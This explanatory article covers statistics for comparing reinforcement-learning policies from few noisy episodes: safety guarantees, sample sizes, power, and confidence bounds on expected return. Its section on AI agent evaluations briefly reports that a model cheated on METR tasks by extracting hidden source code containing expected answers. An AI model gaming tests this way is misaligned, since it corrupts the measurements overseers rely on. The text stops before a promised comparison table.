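# Comparing Two Policies from Few Episodes When Returns Vary Widely, and What This Means for Safety Guarantees

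## Returns, expected returns and what a safety guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical scores, and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. The result is a policy, a rule (possibly a random one) that determines what the system does in each situation. Anyone replacing an old policy with a new one needs to know whether the new one is better and whether it is safe, usually from a limited number of trials. This is a statistical problem, and it gets hard when the same policy's scores vary widely between trials.

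For example, an insulin pump computes each dose for a person with diabetes from a few settings, such as how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers. The settings and the formula that uses them are the policy. One day of treatment is an episode, meaning one complete run of the policy. At midnight the pump scores the day, perhaps by the percentage of hours in which blood sugar stayed in the healthy range, and that total score is the return.

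Now suppose a learning program proposes new settings, and the person tries them for five days and gets returns of 72, 55, 81, 64 and 78, which average 70. The person wants to know the expected return, which is the average return these settings would produce over endlessly many days, but nobody ever observes that number. How far 70 may be from it depends on how much the returns vary from day to day. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of a single return from the expected return, and the standard deviation, σ, is its square root. The five returns give an estimate for σ of about 10.6 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample average and the true average. For n independent episodes it equals σ/√n, which here is 10.6/√5, or about 4.7 points. If the old settings have an expected return of 68, these five days cannot show that the new ones are better. Halving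 the standard error takes four times as many days.

The formula holds only if the days are independent, and they may not be. A cold that lasts all week pushes all five scores in the same direction, so their average is less reliable than σ/√5 suggests.

### Where the variation comes from

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, sort the causes of varying returns by where randomness enters an episode. The starting state can vary, as when a person using an insulin pump wakes up with a different blood sugar each morning. The same action can also have different effects, because a stressful meeting or an unplanned walk changes what a unit of insulin does. Sensors misread, so the policy reacts to slightly wrong information about the state, and actuators are imprecise, so the pump delivers a little more or less insulin than the policy chose. The score itself can contain errors.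 Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, by design.

Returns can vary more in longer episodes. If an episode has T steps whose rewards vary independently, each with standard deviation s, the return has standard deviation s√T. If an early accident lowers the reward at every later step, the standard deviation can approach sT.

Sparse rewards, which arrive only on success, make the return close to all-or-nothing. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), where p is the chance of success. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, as large as the expected return. Rare disasters can also greatly increase the spread of returns that otherwise vary little. Suppose the pump's scoring rule subtracts 1,000 points for a hospital admission, and one day in 200 ends in an admission. The expected return falls by only 5 points, but the standard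 deviation rises from about 11 to about 71.

The spread also depends on the policy, so σ for the old policy is no safe guess at σ for the new one. Flageat and colleagues ran each of their trained policies 256 times and measured the median distance of a return from that policy's median. For a simulated four-legged robot with noise on its actions, policies from one popular algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, had a spread of about 119 points. Policies from an evolution strategy, which searches by perturbing the policy's parameters, had a spread of 0.87 on the same robot with the same noise. (A tiny spread is no merit in itself: a policy that fails identically every time has none at all.)

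### The exact form of the guarantee

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose two numbers: a threshold for the expected return, and an error probability δ, often 0.05. They call an algorithm safe if

Pr(the algorithm releases a policy whose expected return is below the threshold) ≤ δ.

For the insulin pump, the threshold might be 68, the expected return of the old settings. The algorithm uses the data to compute a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below the new settings' true expected return with probability at least 1−δ. It releases the new settings only if this bound exceeds 68. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found" and the old settings stay.

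The probability in that formula is a property of the procedure, taken over the data the algorithm might have received. A particular policy's expected return is a fixed number that either meets the threshold or does not. Thomas and colleagues point out that calling a policy safe describes our belief given the data, not the policy itself.

With δ = 0.05, the formula means that each run has at most a 5% chance of releasing a policy below the threshold, not that 95% of released policies are good. Suppose hospitals run the algorithm once for each of 1,000 patients. On average, it will release settings below the threshold for at most 50 of them. If it releases new settings for 900 patients, those 50 are a small minority. If the data are so noisy that it releases new settings for only 100, half of the released settings could be bad and the guarantee would still hold. An algorithm that never releases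 anything also satisfies the guarantee, which doesn't limit how often the algorithm rejects a policy that was in fact better.

The guarantee also concerns the average return, so it doesn't rule out a terrible first day. Settings with an expected return of 75 exceed a threshold of 68 even if one night in fifty brings a dangerous low, as long as returns on the other nights are high enough to make up for it.

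Thomas and colleagues also assume that the mechanisms that produce starting states, transitions and rewards stay the same over time, and they warn that the guarantee is only approximate when these mechanisms change. A growing child's need for insulin, for example, changes from year to year, so a guarantee based on last year's data is less reliable than its δ implies.

### Three kinds of spread

Papers on reinforcement learning often describe "high variance" as a problem, but the term does not always mean the same thing. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the spread between episodes of one fixed policy from the spread between training runs of one algorithm. For the pump, the spread between episodes is the difference between Monday's and Tuesday's returns under the same settings. The spread between training runs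 is the difference in quality among the ten sets of settings produced by running the learning program ten times from scratch. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the causes of this second spread to nature and nurture, because agents start from different random initial values and then have different experiences.

Chan and colleagues point out in a footnote that the width of a distribution differs from the uncertainty in an estimate of it. That uncertainty is the spread of the estimator, which for a plain average is the standard error. Collecting more data reduces this uncertainty but does not change the width of the distribution.

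How do the sizes compare? Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, measured this for an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from camera images. They picked the five tasks with the highest relative variance from a standard benchmark, trained the agent ten times on each, and evaluated every trained policy on ten episodes. For R training runs with E episodes each, the variance of the overall average splits into two terms:

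(variance between runs)/R + (variance between episodes)/(R × E).

The table gives their standard deviations, in points of return. The last column, computed from the same figures, gives the share of the variance in a ten-episode score that comes from having only ten episodes.

| Task | Standard deviation between training runs | Standard deviation between episodes of one policy | Share due to episodes, after averaging ten |
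|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 283 | 44 | 0.2% |
| Hopper | 99 | 21 | 0.5% |
| Acrobot | 76 | 106 | 16% |
| Finger turn | 235 | 379 | 21% |
| Reacher | 188 | 420 | 33% |

Bjorck and colleagues conclude that evaluating on a limited number of episodes adds little variation to the results compared with the differences between training runs. Going from ten episodes to a hundred would reduce the standard deviation of the result by no more than 20% on any of the five tasks, though they add that the extra episodes might help more in other environments. Many of the differences between runs came from runs that failed early and never recovered, and a few changes to the agent cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third.

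So noisy episodes are not always an obstacle. On the walker task, ten episodes give an estimate of a policy's expected return with a standard error of about 14 points, which is precise enough to tell a failed run from a good one. But the conclusion is about algorithms. For someone deciding whether to release one particular policy, the differences between training runs don't matter. The spread between episodes still does, and in three of the five tasks it was the larger of the two before averaging. For a reacher policy with a typical spread, ten episodes leave a standard error of about 133 points, on a task where the agent averaged 678. Reacher and finger turn, the two tasks where episodes differ most, both have sparse rewards.

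Later work mostly agrees with Bjorck and colleagues, so long as each score averages many episodes. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two small networks, one with memory and one without, 30 times each on a grid-world task, then replayed the finished policies with fresh randomness. With 64 episodes per score, evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between the scores of different runs for the network with memory and 37% for the one without. For single episodes of the memoryless network, the noise variance was about forty times the variance between runs, so its noise share was as low as 37% only because of the averaging. For a yes/no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, 76% of the variance was evaluation noise, and replaying the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. These results come from one task and one algorithm, so the percentages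 will not carry over elsewhere.

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) reports about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, with 50 evaluation episodes after each run. On tasks with continuous actions, differences between tasks accounted for about 75% of the variance for methods that learn from single steps, and hyperparameters, training runs and episodes accounted for the rest. For methods that learn from longer sequences of steps, differences between tasks accounted for only 24–45%.

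The amount of evaluation noise depends on the set-up. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), evaluation is deterministic, so there is no evaluation noise and the same trained model always gets the same score. *JustRUA* (2026) studies robot-controlling agents built on OpenAI's language model GPT-6. Each episode uses several million input tokens and, in contrast, a task's score on a single layout of objects varies too much for one episode per task to be reliable. The study therefore ran the 23 least reliable tasks on four layouts each and the other 19 once. Those 111 episodes gave a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which would take 126 episodes.

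Whether evaluation noise is small compared with the differences between training runs depends on the size of those differences, which varies between studies. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports success rates from about 0.26 to 0.67 across runs with identical settings. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which covers learning from a fixed data set, reports an average variance between runs of 0.001 to 0.006, a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. Evaluation noise that is negligible in the first case could be larger than the differences between runs in the second.

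### Variance as noise and variance as hazard

Variation between episodes makes policies harder to compare, and it can also be bad for the people who live with the results. Flageat and colleagues imagine two breakfast-cooking robots with the same expected return. Robot A cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about once a week. Most people would prefer robot B, which cooks a decent breakfast every day.

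If the superb breakfast scores 100 points, the burnt eggs 0, and robot B's breakfast 85, both robots have an expected return of 85, but A's standard deviation is about 36 and B's is zero. After ten mornings, the estimate of A's expected return still has a standard error of 11 points, while one morning is enough to measure B's exactly. A thousand mornings reduce A's standard error to about 1, which solves the measurement problem, but A still burns the eggs once a week. With a threshold of 80 and enough data, both robots meet the guarantee's requirement.

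A faulty glucose sensor can also make the daily scores vary while the person's actual blood sugar stays steady. This variation is pure noise, so it averages out over enough days.

To account for the hazard, Flageat and colleagues propose ranking policies by the expected return minus α times the spread of returns, where the user picks α. They call this a "lower confidence bound", a name from another field that can cause confusion here. The spread is a property of the policy, so it does not shrink with more episodes, unlike the allowance for uncertainty that is subtracted in a lower confidence bound on the expected return.

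The choice of spread measure also matters. Flageat and colleagues prefer the median distance from the median because a few outliers cannot distort it. For robot A with the scores above, that distance is zero, since the robot scores the median value of 100 on more than half the mornings. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is also zero, so both measures miss the burnt eggs. Chan and colleagues therefore report risk separately from dispersion, using the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Over the worst 15% of mornings, that average is 0 for robot A and 85 for robot B.

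The user can also keep the guarantee as it stands and change the score. If a morning scores 1 when the eggs survive and 0 when they burn, the expected return is the share of mornings without burnt eggs, and a threshold of 0.99 rules out robot A. The user then has to distinguish a robot that burns the eggs on 1% of mornings from one that burns them on 2%, but in ten mornings, usually neither robot will burn any.

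## How many episodes it takes to tell two policies apart

Five days were too few to show that the insulin pump's new settings were better than the old ones. How many days would be enough depends on how often the user is willing to conclude wrongly that the new settings are better, and how often they are willing to miss a real improvement.

The user can declare the new policy better when it isn't, which is a false positive and has probability α. If the safety threshold is the old policy's expected return, α plays the role of δ in the safety guarantee. The user can also miss a real improvement, which is a false negative and has probability β. The power of a test, 1−β, is the probability that it detects a real difference.

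*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) treats the two errors unequally, as most people who compare policies do. The user fixes a limit on the false positive rate α in advance, and the test should then have as much power as the number of episodes allows. A limit on α alone can be met without using the data. For example, declaring the new policy better whenever a uniform random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.05 gives a false positive rate of exactly 5%. The power of this procedure is also 5%, so a test that uses the episodes must have more power than that to be useful.

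### The sample-size formula

Suppose a hospital uses a delivery robot. An episode is one round through the wards, and the return is the share of deliveries that arrive on time, so it lies between 0 and 1. A blocked lift can delay deliveries for a whole round, so returns vary widely, with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. The old policy has an expected return of 0.70 and the new one 0.73, a gap Δ of 0.03, but the hospital doesn't know either expected return. It runs n rounds with each policy and compares the average returns.

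Each average has variance σ²/n. The variances of independent averages add, so the difference between the two averages, D, has the standard error

SE = σ√(2/n).

Unless n is very small, D follows a roughly normal distribution centred on Δ. The hospital declares the new policy better if D exceeds z_α × SE, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 5%, z_α is 1.645. If the two policies are equally good, D exceeds this threshold 5% of the time.

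If the new policy is better by Δ, then D falls short of Δ by more than z_β × SE with probability β. For 80% power, β is 20% and z_β is 0.84. The test has the required power if the bar is exactly that far below Δ:

z_α × SE = Δ − z_β × SE, and therefore Δ = (z_α + z_β) × SE.

Putting in σ√(2/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives the number of episodes per policy:

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ².

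For the robot, this is 2 × 0.09 × 6.18 / 0.0009, or about 1,240 rounds with each policy. At five rounds a day, the comparison takes almost 500 days.

The true gap must be about 2.5 standard errors wide for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many episodes, because the standard error must also be halved. A gap of 0.30 takes 13 episodes per policy, a gap of 0.06 takes about 310, and a gap of 0.015 takes almost 5,000.

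A stricter error rate increases the number of rounds much less than a smaller gap between the policies does. Cutting α from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of fifty, raises the number of rounds by a factor of 2.5. So when a comparison needs too many rounds to be practical, the small gap is usually the reason, and accepting a somewhat higher error rate won't make the comparison feasible.

If the hospital has run the old policy for years and knows its expected return almost exactly, only the new policy's average is uncertain, and 620 rounds with the new policy are enough. For the pump, the same version of the formula gives about 174 days of trying the new settings when σ is 10.6 points and the true gap is 2 points.

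Only the ratio of Δ to σ matters, so scoring the rounds from 0 to 100 doesn't change how many are needed. Changing what the score measures can help. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot that completes 90% of a task and a robot that never moves both have a success rate of zero. In their experiments, tests separated policies sooner when the score gave credit for partial progress. But the test then compares average progress, and a policy can make more progress on average and still finish less often.

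Robot tests usually have far fewer episodes than the formula requires. Both of these papers report 10 to 60 episodes per setting as typical, because people have to reset the scene between attempts and large policies run slowly. An increase in success rate from 45% to 55% is a big improvement by most standards, but detecting it takes about 306 attempts per policy.

### Fifty episodes per policy

If the hospital can run only 50 rounds with each policy, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/50) = 0.06, twice the true gap. The power is about 13%, not much better than the 5% for the procedure that ignores the data. If the hospital skips the test and keeps the policy with the higher average, it keeps the worse one about 31% of the time.

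The few tests that do reach significance overstate the improvement, even when the analysis is done correctly. To be significant, D has to exceed 1.645 × 0.06, or about 0.099, which is more than three times the true gap of 0.03. The average significant result is about 0.13, more than four times the true gap. A hospital that relies on such a result and expects 13 extra on-time deliveries per hundred will get three.

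Gelman and Carlin (2014) name these problems in *Beyond Power Calculations*. A type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction, and a type M (magnitude) error is one of the wrong size. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of significant results divided by the true effect. The table gives both kinds of error for the robot, assuming the hospital tests in both directions with a 5% false positive rate in each direction.

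| Rounds per policy | Power | Chance that the worse policy has the higher average | Share of significant results that favour the worse policy | Smallest significant difference, as a multiple of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 41% | 28% | 7.4 |
| 50 | 13% | 31% | 11% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 26% | 16% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 500 | 47% | 6% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 1,240 | 80% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 0.7 |

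Gelman and Carlin find the same pattern in general. Exaggerated estimates become a problem when power falls below about 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it falls below about 10%. Both problems nearly vanish at 80% power.

Their main example is a study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl, a statistically significant result with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research on sex ratios at birth has mostly found differences of around 1 point or less, and a sample of 2,972 is far too small to measure a difference of that size reliably. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this design would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average. At 0.3 points, the sign would be wrong about 40% of the time.

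These calculations need a value for the true gap. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking this value from outside the data, for instance from how much earlier updates improved the robot. The difference observed in the data is the wrong value to use. If the hospital observes a difference of 0.13 and calculates the power for a gap of 0.13, it gets about 70%, and the test seems adequate. Gelman and Carlin also warn against using the smallest gap that would matter in practice, since the true gap may well be smaller.

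Gelman (2016) wrote in a blog post that he wouldn't typically use these tools in his own work, because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by whether it is significant. Lakens (2025) quotes a later remark in which Gelman describes the calculations as having mainly rhetorical value, and contrasts it with the much firmer recommendation in the original paper. I don't think these reservations matter much for choosing policies. A scientist can simply report an estimate with its uncertainty, but the hospital has to release the new policy or keep the old one. If it decides by a threshold, the policies it releases will have inflated scores.

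### Why a cleverer test cannot escape

So far the hospital has simply compared two averages. A better method might extract more information from the same 50 rounds, but in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) prove limits on what any method can do. Best-arm identification means finding which of several options with random payoffs has the highest average payoff. The options are called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. In the hospital's case, the options are the two policies and the payoffs are their returns.

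The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the new policy's expected return is 0.73 and the old one's is 0.70. In the second, both are 0.715. A test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate has to favour the new policy at least 80% of the time in the first world and at most 5% of the time in the second. The test's result depends only on the returns, so if their distribution is nearly the same in both worlds, the test will favour the new policy about equally often in both.

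The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the distribution of returns differs between the two worlds. It is the average evidence one episode supplies for the first world over the second, where evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the return is in the first world. For two normal distributions with the same σ and means m apart, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). Each policy's expected return differs by 0.015 between the two worlds, so one round supplies 0.015²/(2 × 0.09) = 0.00125 units of evidence.

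Evidence from independent episodes adds up. Kaufmann and colleagues show that the expected total must be at least

x log(x/y) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−y)),

where x and y are the probabilities that the test favours the new policy in the first and the second world. For x = 0.8 and y = 0.05 this comes to 1.91 units. At 0.00125 units per round, the hospital needs at least 1,525 rounds in total, or about 760 per policy.

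No test with these error rates can average fewer rounds than that, even if it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the hospital fixes the number of rounds in advance and splits them equally, it can't improve on 1,240, because comparing averages is already the most powerful test for normally distributed returns.

The published theorem covers a more demanding task, in which the tester must name the better policy with probability at least 1−δ however small the gap turns out to be. If both policies have normally distributed returns with the same known σ, the average total number of episodes is at least

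(8σ²/Δ²) × log(1/(2.4δ)).

The 8 comes from choosing a second world in which both policies move half the gap towards each other, so each episode supplies only (Δ/2)²/(2σ²) = Δ²/(8σ²) units. For the robot, with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,700 rounds in total. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a simple procedure whose average matches the bound as δ approaches zero, so the bound is not just an artefact of the proof.

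The simulations covered an easy problem, with a gap of Δ = 0.5, and a hard one, with Δ = 0.01. Both had σ = 0.5 and were run a million times. Because the gap is fifty times smaller in the hard problem, the factor 8σ²/Δ² is 2,500 times larger, at 20,000 instead of 8. The error rates of the procedures tested fell at about the predicted speed as samples were added.

The argument assumes that episodes are independent, that returns are normally distributed, and that the guarantee must cover every pair of policies in the class. Relaxing the first or third assumption may make the comparison easier. If both policies can face the same blocked lift on the same morning, the hospital can compare them round by round, and the bound for independent draws no longer applies. A tester who already knows something about the two policies, such as that the new one can't be worse, also faces an easier problem.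 The normality assumption matters less, because the bound for returns that are only success or failure has nearly the same form for small gaps, with p(1−p) in place of σ².

If the standard deviations differ, the best plan divides the episodes in proportion to them, and 8σ² becomes 2(σ₁ + σ₂)². For example, if the new policy's standard deviation is three times the old one's, the tester should run the new policy three times as often. This takes 20% fewer episodes than an equal split, and the saving can never exceed half.

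A learning program may also propose ten candidates instead of one. The hospital then has to run enough rounds to rule out every policy but the best, and those closest to the best take the most rounds. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) proves a tight lower bound on the number of rounds needed for any number of policies, though only for families of distributions with a single parameter, such as those for success-or-failure outcomes.

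### Does a gap matter if nobody can detect it?

One could argue that if 50 rounds per policy aren't enough to tell two policies apart, they must be almost equally good, so it hardly matters which one the hospital picks.

A short comparison can keep the average loss small even if it often picks the worse policy. Suppose the hospital always keeps the policy with the higher average after 50 rounds each. If the gap is 0.03, it picks the worse policy 31% of the time and loses 0.03 per round when it does, an average loss of 0.009 per round. With a larger gap, each mistake loses more, but mistakes are less frequent. The average loss peaks at about 0.01 per round, when the gap is about 0.045. A 500-day comparison would make no sense for a robot that will make only a few hundred more rounds before the hospital replaces it.

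But the reply holds only if the harm of a wrong choice is proportional to the gap, which isn't true when there is a safety threshold. Suppose the hospital has determined that patients on timed medication are at risk if the expected share of on-time deliveries falls below 0.72. Then one policy is acceptable and the other is not, even though they differ by only 0.03. The problem gets worse when the return records rare harms. A policy that causes an accident on 4% of rounds and one that causes an accident on 1% also differ by only 0.03, but the first causes accidents four times as often.

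The reply also fails when the policy runs many times. A manufacturer with robots in many hospitals might log 1,000 rounds a day, each with 20 deliveries. A gap of 0.03 then means 600 more late deliveries a day, or about 219,000 a year. The uncertainty in the 50-round comparison stays the same however many robots later use the result.

The manufacturer can also gather evidence faster, since its robots complete 1,240 rounds with each policy in two and a half days. It may therefore be able to quickly detect a gap that one hospital can't, provided that it assigns policies to rounds at random and that differences between hospitals don't raise σ much. But it has to expose patients to the possibly worse policy to find out, and a safety test is supposed to come before that.

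### Current tests of AI agents

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by several coding agents at 500 software-repair tasks, running every configuration ten times on the full set. The score of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used. Scores still varied when the model's sampling temperature was set to zero, which should in theory remove the randomness. Two attempts at the same task would differ in a word or two near the start and then take different steps, and sometimes only one of them solved the task.

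The typical standard deviation of a full run's score was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, since halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Each run covers 500 tasks, so 36 runs are 18,000 attempts per agent. Drawing new tasks for every run would require even more attempts, because differences in task difficulty would add to the noise. Using the same 500 tasks each time avoids this, but the result then applies only to those tasks.

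Many published comparisons use one run per agent, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Some researchers have started to run more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows these recommendations in a study of coding agents on a single task, with 52 runs for each pairing it compares. By the formula, 52 runs are enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation.

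Longer tasks are more expensive to repeat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. AISI describes one test, "The Last Ones", as a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, and estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

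Six successes in 10 attempts against 3 in 10 is weak evidence that one model is better than the other. Given 9 successes in 20 attempts, chance alone would split them between the models at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts. Against 3 successes in 10, the other model would have needed 9 to bring this figure below 5%. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, the sample-size formula would call for about 31 attempts per model, even with a one-sided test.

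AISI was mainly asking whether models can complete such attacks at all, and a single success is enough to show that they can. The new version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are much weaker evidence of which of two models is more capable. AISI also reports the average number of steps each model completes, and comparing those averages may distinguish models with fewer attempts.

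Running the same tasks more often doesn't always help, because the number of tasks can be the limit. METR, a research non-profit, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate for a strong model depends mostly on the longest tasks in the set, which are few. AISI makes similar estimates for cyberattacks at an 80% success rate, and has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results put almost no upper limit on its time horizon.

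METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The model cheated in many attempts, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR counted those attempts as failures. When METR discarded them instead, it had no data left for several of the long tasks. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

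When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate went above 270 hours. More attempts wouldn't show whether to use 11 hours or 270, since the disagreement is about what counts as a success. More long tasks would narrow each interval, but only once METR had decided how to score the cheating. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

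## Confidence bounds on an expected return and why they are wide

If a hospital already knows that its old delivery policy has an expected return of 0.70, it can run only the new policy and release it if the lower confidence bound on its expected return exceeds 0.70. Most such bounds are the average return minus an allowance for error, called the width. For 100 rounds, a standard deviation of 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the standard methods give widths from 0.05 to 0.17. The new policy's true expected return is only 0.03 above the threshold, so the hospital will usually reject it whichever method it uses.

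Even a width of 0.03 isn't quite enough, because the bound then exceeds 0.70 only if the average return exceeds 0.73. If the true expected return is 0.73, that happens about half the time.

### Hoeffding's bound

A distribution-free bound holds for every distribution of returns within a known range. Hoeffding proved the best-known one in 1963. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state it in a form that gives this lower bound for independent returns between 0 and 1:

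average − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the width is √(3.00/200), or about 0.12. If returns lie between a and b instead, the width grows by the factor b − a.

The formula doesn't contain the standard deviation, so the width is the same for a policy that almost always scores 0.73 and for one that swings between 0 and 1. The bound has to be valid for both, so it allows for the largest standard deviation possible for returns between 0 and 1, which is 0.5. The robot's returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, so this alone makes the bound 1.67 times too wide.

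The second factor is that Hoeffding's proof uses an inequality that holds at every sample size but overstates the probability of large errors. For a policy with σ = 0.5, Hoeffding's width equals 2.45 standard errors. A normally distributed average lies more than 2.45 standard errors above its expected value only 0.7% of the time, and 1.645 standard errors would be enough for an error rate of 5%. Together, the two factors make Hoeffding's bound about 2.5 times as wide as a normal approximation. Because width is proportional to 1/√n, the hospital needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same width.

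The bound also applies only to a policy that the hospital chose before it saw the data. If the hospital tests ten policies and wants all ten bounds to hold at once, it has to replace δ with δ/10, as in Maurer and Pontil's version for finite sets of hypotheses. With 100 rounds per policy, this increases the width from 0.12 to 0.16.

### Using the observed variance

Bennett's inequality uses the variance and gives a width of √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n). For the robot, this is 0.083, compared with 0.12 from Hoeffding's inequality. But the hospital can't compute this width because it doesn't know σ.

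Maurer and Pontil replace the true variance with the sample variance V, computed from the same returns. Their empirical Bernstein bound is

average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)).

The empirical Bernstein bound needs independent returns in a known range, here 0 to 1, but the returns don't all have to come from the same distribution. For the robot, its first term is 0.081 and its second is 0.087, for a total of about 0.17. At 100 rounds, this makes it wider than Hoeffding's bound. About half of the width comes from the second term, which allows for the sample variance being lower than the true variance.

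The second term shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n, so it matters less as n grows. For the robot, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes narrower than Hoeffding's at about 445 rounds. The advantage is much larger for policies whose returns vary little. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, the empirical Bernstein bound has a width of 0.013, a third of Hoeffding's 0.039.

### Anderson's bound

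Anderson's bound, from 1969, uses the whole distribution of the observed returns. The share of observed returns below any given value is close to the true share, and a known inequality limits how far apart the two can be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, use a version in which this limit is

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

If z₁ to zₙ are the returns in increasing order and z₀ is the lowest possible return, the lower bound is

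zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) × min(1, i/n + ε),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1.

Anderson's bound replaces the best share ε of the observed returns with the worst possible return and averages again. For the robot, ε is about 0.14. If the best 14% of rounds all scored 1, replacing them with zeros lowers the average by 0.14, which is the width. Unlike the two previous bounds, it requires every return to come from the same distribution.

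### Betting against a candidate value

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct bounds from an imaginary game. Suppose someone claims that the new policy's expected return is only 0.60. The hospital starts with a capital of 1 and bets before every round that the return will be above 0.60. With a bet of size λ, a return of X multiplies its capital by

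1 + λ(X − 0.60).

At λ = 0.8, a return of 0.9 raises the capital by 24%, and a return of 0.3 lowers it by 24%. The hospital can choose each bet using all earlier returns, but not the one it is betting on. λ has to stay below 1/0.60 so that the capital can't become negative.

If the claim is true, the factor averages 1 in every round, so no betting strategy makes money on average, and the expected capital after 100 rounds is still 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be higher than 1. So if the hospital's capital reaches 20, which is 1/δ, the hospital can reject the claim with an error probability of at most 5%. With a true expected return of 0.73, reaching 20 typically takes 40 to 45 rounds.

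The hospital plays the same game against every candidate value at once. The lower bound is the smallest value that it hasn't rejected.

The bound is valid for any betting strategy, but its width depends on the strategy because small bets earn too little and large ones lose too much in bad rounds. For a fixed number of rounds, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a bet that, in the one-sided case, equals √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nσ̂²)), where σ̂ is the standard deviation estimated from earlier returns. For the robot, this is about 0.82. A simpler variant of their method has a closed formula, and its width approaches σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) as n grows, or about 0.073 at 100 rounds. The hospital would get the same limit from Bennett's inequality if it knew σ. In their simulations, the betting version was narrower still for returns with low variance and a lopsided distribution, and about the same as the older bounds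 for fair coin flips.

Betting bounds also don't require independent episodes. Each return only has to have the same expected value given everything that came before. If the spread of the robot's returns depends on how the previous round went, the bound still holds. It fails if a broken lift lowers the expected return for a whole week. (The same game also works as a sequential test, because the hospital can stop as soon as its capital reaches 20.)

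### Student's t and the bootstrap

Approximate bounds are narrower because they assume more. Student's t bound is

average − t × S/√n,

where S is the sample standard deviation and t comes from a table. For 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, t is 1.66, so the robot's bound has a width of 0.05. The formula is exact if returns are normally distributed. Otherwise, it relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent returns with a finite variance is roughly normal, but not how many are enough.

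The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the data. The hospital draws 100 returns at random from its 100 observed returns, putting each one back before drawing the next, and computes their average. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the simplest version of the bound is the value that 5% of these averages fall below. Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated"), which shifts this cut-off to correct for bias and lopsided data. Both versions assume that the observed returns resemble the true distribution well enough to be used in its place.

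The table compares the widths for the robot.

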